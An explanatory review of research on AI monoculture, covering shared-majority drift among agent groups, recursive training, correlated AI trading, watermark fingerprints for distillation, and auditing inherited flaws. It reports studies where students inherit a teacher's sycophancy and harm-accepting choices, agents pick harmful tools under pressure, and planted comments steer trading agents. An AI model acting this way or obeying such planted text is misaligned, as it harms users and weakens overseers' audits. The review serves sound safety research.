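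Both patterns appeared in the experiments. Groups of Google's Gemma 3 27B that started evenly split always moved toward "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification", but when about 90% of a group started with "biological sex classification", the group nearly always stayed there. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups of the same model always ended up supporting renewable energy. The researchers estimated that groups could get stuck on the opinion they would not otherwise choose for more than 60% of opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a Gemini model and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. Larger models generally followed the majority more than smaller ones from the same family.

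De Marzo and colleagues call these stuck groups misaligned, but they mean only that the groups hold the opposite opinion from the one they would reach after an even start. That opinion need not be harmful. Every group consisted of copies of one model, so the study can't show whether a mixed group would resist the majority better. But it suggests that if most agents in a group had learned the same mistake from one teacher, this initial majority could lead the others to adopt it.

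### Conversations that stop moving

Longer conversations between agents seem to narrow in a different way. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model talk for 1,000 rounds with no set topic. They did this three times with each of five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V3, and used embeddings to compare the meaning of the text in successive blocks of ten rounds.

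The agents kept using new words but stayed close to where they began. The average cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the first ten rounds and the last 500 was 0.192. Human discussions on Reddit, matched for topic and length, moved 0.140 further from their starting points.

Kong and colleagues then tried 13 remedies, including different prompts, more agents, and groups that mixed model families. None reliably widened the range of meaning. Raising the temperature setting from 0 to 2, which makes word choice more random, gave Microsoft's Phi-4 a vocabulary about 36 times as large but cut its movement from 0.15 to 0.02. Training a model to be more diverse made separate conversations differ from each other, but only because each broke down into its own repetitive nonsense.

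This is weaker evidence about monoculture than it appears, because a single model talking to itself leveled off in much the same way, so the narrowing doesn't require several agents. Different models also didn't converge on the same views. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.6 Luna drifted toward collectivism while GPT-4-mini and Phi-4 drifted toward individualism, and a classifier could still tell which model had written a late passage. Most of the remedies were tested with only three runs per model, so the tests could have missed a moderate benefit from mixing models. Still, a team of agents left alone to explore a problem may consider fewer ideas than its size suggests, even if its members come from different companies.

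### Models that learn from models' text

Diversity can also shrink from one generation of models to the next, as developers train on text that earlier models wrote. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) analyze this mathematically in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*. In each round, every model trains on its own source of real data plus a weighted mixture of models' output, and the result depends on which models' output each one trains on.

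A simple case shows why. Suppose lab A's human-written text averages 10 words per sentence and lab B's averages 22, and each lab's model reproduces the average of everything it trains on. If both labs give human text and model text equal weight, the long-run averages are:

- 10 and 22 if each model trains on its own output
- 14 and 18 if each trains on the other's output
- 16 and 22 if A trains on B's output and B trains on its own

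The last case resembles distillation, since only the student changes. If A used nine parts of B's output to one part of human text, its average would end up at 20.8, almost the same as B's. Wei and colleagues prove a general limit on how much diversity can survive, and their experiments with synthetic data and small images agreed with the theory.

Lost diversity may also make later models worse. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, compared groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small language models. Every group had the same total amount of training text, so each model in a larger group saw less of it. The models first trained on Wikipedia articles. In each later round, they wrote new text, the researchers pooled and shuffled it, and each model trained on an equal share. The researchers scored the models on perplexity, which measures how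 poorly a model predicts real Wikipedia text.

A single model did best over the first two or three rounds but then deteriorated quickly. Over all ten rounds, the group of four had the best average score. With larger models, a group of 16 did best over ten rounds. Replacing a tenth of the model-written text with real text in each round helped the single model most, but hardly changed which group size was best.

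Hodel and West's main explanation is that a model has little to learn from its own output but can still learn from another's. They also suggest a reason that has less to do with diversity, which is that once the pooled text is bad, a model in a large group does better partly because it trains on less of it. They report that neither the amount of data nor the number of models fully accounts for the result. The experiment used models thousands of times smaller than commercial ones and discarded nearly all the human text, which developers don't usually do. According to *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025), several studies have found that adding model-written text to the original data, instead of replacing it, keeps errors within bounds.

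In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, Liu and Han (2026) trained eight small open models for five generations on a shared pool of one another's text. They varied the share written by one of the eight, Microsoft's Phi-2, from an eighth to nine tenths. The models drifted together, and when all contributed equally, common function words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words. A larger share for Phi-2 never brought the others closer to its style, and at nine tenths they ended up further from it than with equal shares. The larger share mainly slowed the drift, by about two and a half generations.

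This is evidence against the simplest worry about a dominant teacher, but it covers only the least direct way one model can influence another. The models continued short passages of text, whereas in deliberate distillation a student learns to answer the same questions as its teacher. Whether the eight models grew more alike also depended on the encoder used to measure their spread. The spread fell by about four fifths with an encoder designed to compare meaning, but stayed flat with another.

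### What happens in a market

Finance is the clearest case of harm growing faster than the number of failures, because everyone who sells lowers the price for everyone else. But similar behavior can also be useful in markets. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market for one asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Language models traded alongside programs that bought and sold at random. The price stayed closer to the true value when language models made up a larger share of the traders.

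The researchers then gave every language model the same eight comments in each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high. Adding more language models now moved the price further from the true value. When they were the only traders, that distance was on average five to seven times as large as in the market with only random traders.

That result shows the danger of shared information more than of shared models. The comments contained instructions for the agents to trade on a lower value, which would have misled any trader who believed them. Each simulated market also used only one language model, so the experiment didn't test whether a mixture of models would have done better.

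In a separate test, Ross and colleagues compared the trading decisions of seven different models in 64 scenarios. They removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between price and true value, then measured how correlated the rest was across models. As with panels of AI judges, averaging over more models reduces the variance only to a floor set by that correlation. The floor was 0.010, about half of a single model's variance of 0.021.

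Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated, while sharing a developer made no significant difference. A bank that buys models from several leading developers may therefore gain less independence than it expects. But there were only 21 pairs, and sharing a developer is not the same as sharing a teacher, so the result provides little evidence about distillation.

*Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (2026) models AI traders that represent the market in similar ways. These traders build up debt in calm periods, then all sell at once to reduce it after a shock. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) reviews research on a similar, older problem in finance, in which shared rules for managing risk cause the market to amplify an outside shock.

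These models show how a crash could happen but don't estimate how likely one is. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that a fault in a shared AI model reaches every agent at once, but describes its numbers as illustrative.

### Past monocultures and real accidents

Warnings about AI monoculture often cite disasters from other fields. Hodel and West mention the potato blight behind the Irish famine of the 1840s and the similar behavior of large banks before the financial crisis of 2007–08. Ross and colleagues cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms with similar rules briefly erased almost $1 trillion in market value.

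Hedden and Raghavan caution against condemning shared algorithms based on a quick analogy with crop monoculture. One important difference is that blight spreads from plant to plant, while a flaw in one finished model doesn't spread to another. Two student models with the same teacher fail together only if both encounter a situation that triggers the flaw, or if something such as a market price connects them.

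Computer security is a closer parallel. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite a 2003 report in which Geer and others warned that the dominance of Microsoft's products put security at risk, since one attack can work on every machine with the same software. But identical software is also easier to fix, because one company can write a single patch for every copy. Distilled models may lack that advantage. If 20 developers' models inherit a flaw, correcting the teacher doesn't fix students that are already trained, so each developer has to fix its own.

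None of these disasters involved language models, and none of the studies above traces a real accident to distillation. Such an accident would be hard to recognize, since most developers don't disclose which models they distilled from. Investigators would have to identify the teacher that the failed models shared, show that it had the same flaw, and check whether models with other teachers handled the same cases correctly.

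## Whether shared ancestry makes models easier to audit

Models distilled from one teacher can inherit the same flaw and fail together, but auditors who find the flaw in the teacher can cover every student with one investigation. This works only if the auditors know which models share the teacher, the students inherited the flaw, and a repair works on existing students. The evidence on all three conditions is mixed.

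### One audit for twenty models

Hedden and Raghavan make the basic argument about discrimination in hiring. When every firm uses the same algorithm, its ranking determines who gets a job, so an auditor can study that ranking. With several algorithms, the result also depends on how they interact. Suppose two firms each hire one person, and the first ranks the candidates A, B, C while the second ranks them A, C, B. If the first firm picks first, B ends up without a job, but if the second picks first, C does, so neither ranking alone explains who was left out. Hedden and Raghavan present easier auditing as a possible advantage of monoculture but don't measure how large it is.

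The example of 20 models that each have a 5% chance of a hidden flaw shows how large the advantage could be. Suppose one audit finds and repairs a flaw 80% of the time. If the flaws are independent, auditing one model lowers the expected number of flawed models by 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. If all 20 models inherit the same flaw or none do, and the repair works on all of them, one audit lowers that number by 20 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.8. The table also shows the average harm when harm grows with the square of the number of failures. It assumes that a second audit of a shared flaw is independent of the first.

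| Audits | Flawed models, independent flaws | Flawed models, shared flaw | Average harm, independent flaws | Average harm, shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.95 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.2 | 1.83 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 1.72 | 0.8 |

After one audit, the shared flaw still does more harm on average, because there is a 1% chance that all 20 models fail together, but after two audits it does less. Shared ancestry could therefore make the whole group safer if several auditors look for the flaw in different ways and share their findings.

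The benefit shrinks quickly when the conditions hold only in part. Suppose half of each model's risk comes from the teacher, auditors can identify half of the students, and the repair works on half of those. One audit then lowers the expected number of flawed models by 0.8 × ½ × ½ × ½ = 0.1, to 0.9, which is barely better than the 0.96 for independent flaws.

### Fingerprints that a teacher can plant

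Researchers can sometimes infer a model's teacher from the grammar of the model's output. The teacher's developer can make this easier by watermarking the teacher's output. *TextSeal* (2026) calls a watermark "radioactive" if a model trained on the marked text inherits a detectable bias toward certain tokens.

Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, start from a common kind of watermark. At each step, a secret key and the last two tokens select half of the vocabulary as a "green list", which looks random to anyone without the key. The developer makes the teacher slightly more likely to choose green tokens. A student that trains on enough of this text will also choose them slightly more than half the time. If a suspected student picks a green token at a share *g* of *n* test positions, the chance that an unrelated model would reach that share is at most

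exp[−2n(g − ½)²].

With 10,000 positions, a share of 52% gives a bound of about 0.0003, which is strong evidence of distillation. A share of 51% gives 0.14, which is weak evidence.

The older method raises the scores of all green tokens equally, including many that the student would hardly ever use. Xu and colleagues instead use a small stand-in for the unknown student to estimate which tokens will pass on the bias most effectively. They adjust each token's score in proportion to

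q(t) × [1 − L] if the token is green, and −q(t) × L if it isn't,

where q(t) is the stand-in's probability for the token and L is the total probability of all green tokens. If L is one half, a green token with a probability of 0.4 gets a boost of 0.2, while one with a probability of 0.001 gets only 0.0005.

In the most realistic test, the investigator saw only the student's text, didn't have its training data, and used a stand-in from a different model family. The new method detected 55% of 100 students trained on fingerprinted mathematics answers, compared with 24% for the older method. Neither wrongly flagged any of 100 students trained on unmarked answers. However, the teacher solved only 67% of the problems with a fingerprint this strong, compared with about 80% with a weaker one. Detection was also harder when only part of the student's training data was fingerprinted, as would happen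 if a lab mixed several teachers.

Newer watermarks avoid most of that drawback by leaving the teacher's average token probabilities unchanged. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) presents a better way to detect these watermarks in students. The method takes a suspected student's answers and calculates how training on them would change a small reference model. It then makes the same calculation for text the teacher wrote under its real key and under many decoy keys. If the student's result matches the real key's result better than it matches nearly all the decoys' results, the student probably learned from the watermarked text.

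Chang and colleagues tested watermark detection on students of a DeepSeek reasoning model, allowing false alarms in 0.1% of cases. They detected 79% of students when the watermark used a window of one token and 45% when it used three, compared with 29% and 1.3% for the previous method. Compression and reinforcement learning did not prevent detection. Further training on unmarked text made detection harder for anyone who could see only the student's answers, though the signal remained in the weights.

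A fingerprint can also be in how a model's answers connect ideas. In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model to build the conclusions of its mathematics answers on private templates, which specify how ideas relate but leave the wording free. To test a suspected copy, they count how many of 100 answers fit a template. They estimate that an unmarked model would match by chance at most about 3 times, and they require more than 22 matches to keep the risk of a false alarm below one in a thousand.

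The method passed all 57 tests on marked models, including after compression and rewording, with no false alarms on three unmarked ones. Those tests mostly concern altered copies, though. Sun and colleagues tested distillation on one small Qwen model with 1,000 training examples. When 50 of the examples were mathematics problems, 57 of the student's 100 answers fit a template. When none were, the test failed. A fingerprint in mathematics could therefore miss a lab that distilled only coding skills.

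According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic has watermarked the text of Claude models released since August 2026. The watermark could eventually reveal which models learned from Claude, but only to someone with the key, so a hospital choosing two models to check drug doses could not run the test itself. A provider has a commercial reason to look for copying but less reason to tell a rival's customers which flaws the rival's model may have inherited. An independent body that held several companies' keys could look for copying and tell customers about those flaws. It would still miss some models that learned from watermarked text, along with any that learned only from older, unmarked text.

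### Whether the students have the teacher's flaw

Knowing a model's teacher helps an auditor only with traits that students inherit. In experiments, students picked up a teacher's attitudes to risk much more fully than its survey opinions, and they hardly picked up its refusals at all when trained on ordinary written answers. Auditors may therefore learn a good deal about students from a teacher's attitude to risk, but little from its refusals.

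Auditors also cannot always tell from the training data or the finished student which traits the teacher has passed on. Madl (2026) found in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* that the right test depends on which part of the network carries the trait. In small image-recognition networks, Madl could predict before training how much a student would inherit. The test measured how closely the student's first training step pointed in the direction the teacher had moved during its own training. This measure had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with the actual transfer.

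No such screen worked reliably for language models. In one experiment, Madl excluded a company's name from what the student was trained to predict, but the student's probability of producing that name still rose about 2,500-fold, to an average of 0.40, because related tokens passed on the preference. A scan of the finished model for unusually likely words can find this kind of trait, and a small edit to the model's output layer can remove it.

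Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong, was harder to detect. The students acquired about 63% of the teacher's sycophancy even though Madl had excluded words of agreement and correction from the training signal. Four kinds of audit missed it in two model families, though Madl could measure it by testing for sycophancy directly.

The best argument for auditing the teacher is that once auditors find a flaw there, they know what to test for in its students. A targeted test is much easier than an open-ended search. Finding no flaws in the teacher is less informative, because students can acquire new ones in later training.

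### Repairing models that already exist

If a lab distills its next model from a corrected teacher, that model may have the fix too, but each existing student must be repaired separately. Developers could share a repair method, though it may not work on every student.

Tang and Yen tried three repairs on students of the harm-accepting Qwen3 teacher and on students of the unaltered one. The first was SFT on 5,000 safe answers. The second used 5,000 general safety comparisons for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers. The third was DPO on 5,000 dilemmas like those in the test. The table gives the share of test dilemmas in which each student avoided harm.

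| Student and teacher | No repair | Safety SFT | General DPO | Targeted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, unaltered teacher | 46% | 3% | 52% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harm-accepting teacher | 31% | 3% | 39% | 39% |
| Granite-4.1-8B, unaltered teacher | 45% | 8% | 73% | 63% |
| Granite-4.1-8B, harm-accepting teacher | 28% | 4% | 66% | 55% |

General DPO made every student more cautious, but it didn't remove the teacher's influence. The gap between the two Qwen2.5 students fell only from 15 to 13 points, while the gap between the Granite students fell from 17 to 7. If the goal is instead for the harm-accepting teacher's student to avoid harm more often than the unaltered teacher's student did before any repair, general DPO succeeded with Granite but not with Qwen2.5. The same repair therefore needs a separate test on each model.

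Safety SFT made the students much less cautious and made them comply with harmful requests more often, which shows that a standard safety dataset can make an inherited flaw worse.

A repair can also work only in situations that look dangerous. Tang and Yen tested whether the students, acting as agents under pressure, would use a tool with harmful consequences. In scenarios where the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher used a tool, it chose the harmful one 75% of the time when the tool's name sounded harmful and 86% when the name sounded innocent. After general DPO, these rates fell to 26% and 70%. Even the 26% may be too low, because more than half of the scenarios ended early and the benchmark counted those as safe.

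The effect also persisted when another model rewrote the teacher's answers before training, perhaps because much of the signal survives rewriting. Tang and Yen took the words at which the two altered teachers had diverged and checked them in the versions rewritten by Qwen2.5. About 63 to 66% still marked a divergence, compared with 6 to 12% of randomly chosen words.

Replacing some of the training answers was more effective. When half of the answers came from the unaltered teacher, the Qwen2.5 student avoided harm 47% of the time, about as often as a student trained only on that teacher. With Granite, this took three quarters of the answers. But this method requires retraining the student, which takes more resources than a patch, and a second teacher without the same flaw.

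Liu and colleagues studied repair more systematically by giving Llama-3.1-8B political leanings and then trying to remove them. They created eleven versions of the model, from one that always sided with Republicans to one that sided with Democrats 99% of the time, and trained each further on different mixtures of the two groups' answers.

- With a second round of SFT, all eleven versions became balanced when 40 to 60% of the new answers were Democratic.
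- With DPO, a balanced mixture left the models close to where they started. Strongly partisan models needed a clear majority of answers from the other side.
- With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, some models never became balanced, whatever the mixture.

GRPO trains a model by comparing the rewards for several of its answers to the same question. If a partisan model gives the same answer every time, the rewards don't differ and it has nothing to learn from, which may explain why some leanings remained.

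SFT did best here but worst in Tang and Yen's experiment, probably because the training data differed. Liu and colleagues trained on direct answers to the kind of question they were trying to correct, while Tang and Yen's safety answers were about other situations. A developer who knows exactly which opinion is wrong may therefore be able to remove it with SFT. However, SFT tends to exaggerate any imbalance in its data, so slightly lopsided training data could push the model too far the other way. Leanings inherited through distillation might also respond differently from these, which Liu and colleagues planted with survey answers.

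Even after a successful repair, a customer's fine-tuning could bring back part of the original flaw. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the models once more, on answers opposed to their current leaning. Where later training had reversed a model's first leaning, this changed 35 to 37% of the relevant answers after two stages of training and 62 to 83% after three. Where the model had kept its first leaning, it changed only 20 to 26% after two stages and 25 to 28% after three. Auditors should therefore test a repaired model again after a customer fine-tunes it.

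### When the auditor has the same flaw

Suppose an AI auditor learned from the same teacher as the models it checks, and this makes it miss half of the shared flaws it would otherwise have caught. One audit of the 20 related models would then leave an average of 0.6 flawed models instead of 0.2, and a second auditor from the same lineage would catch little that the first missed. Fingerprints could help developers avoid such pairings, but choosing a model from another family only slightly reduces the number of false claims that both models accept.

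Gorbett and colleagues developed a way to detect some of these shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give two models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is below 72" and "61 is above 72". A model that accepts both claims is wrong about one, so if both models do this, they share an error. The fraction of pairs on which this happens, called the consistency floor, is a lower bound on the true rate of false agreement.

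Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim, so the consistency floor is 6%, while false agreement is 10%. In the other 4, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. Because that model doesn't contradict itself, the test can't prove a shared error.

Across four datasets, the floor accounted for 71 to 98% of the false agreement in the models' yes-or-no answers. Much of this was because the models answered yes too readily. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for this bias, the range fell to 30 to 78%. On three of the datasets, typically 8 to 37% of what two models both accepted was false, but the floor was only 2 to 11%.

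More unlabeled data of the same kind would not close this gap, because switching which claim in each pair is true would change the models' errors without changing their answers. The floor can fall to nearly zero as models become more consistent, however many mistakes they still share. This seriously limits the test's use for auditing distilled models, because a student that has thoroughly learned a teacher's false belief will probably accept the false claim and reject its opposite. The test also requires claims that are either true or false, so it can't check whether two models are both too willing to risk harm.

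Gorbett and colleagues also trained a classifier to find likely shared errors from the models' internal activations. Of the 10% of jointly accepted claims it ranked as most likely to be shared errors, 31 to 48% were false, depending on the dataset, compared with 5 to 18% of claims chosen at random. This ranking could help human reviewers decide what to check first. But the classifier needed labeled examples, and its score for separating shared errors from true claims fell from 0.82 to about 0.65 on datasets it was not trained on, where 0.5 is chance. Auditors therefore still need some answers from a source outside the models' lineage, such as an experiment, an original record or an expert who worked without AI.
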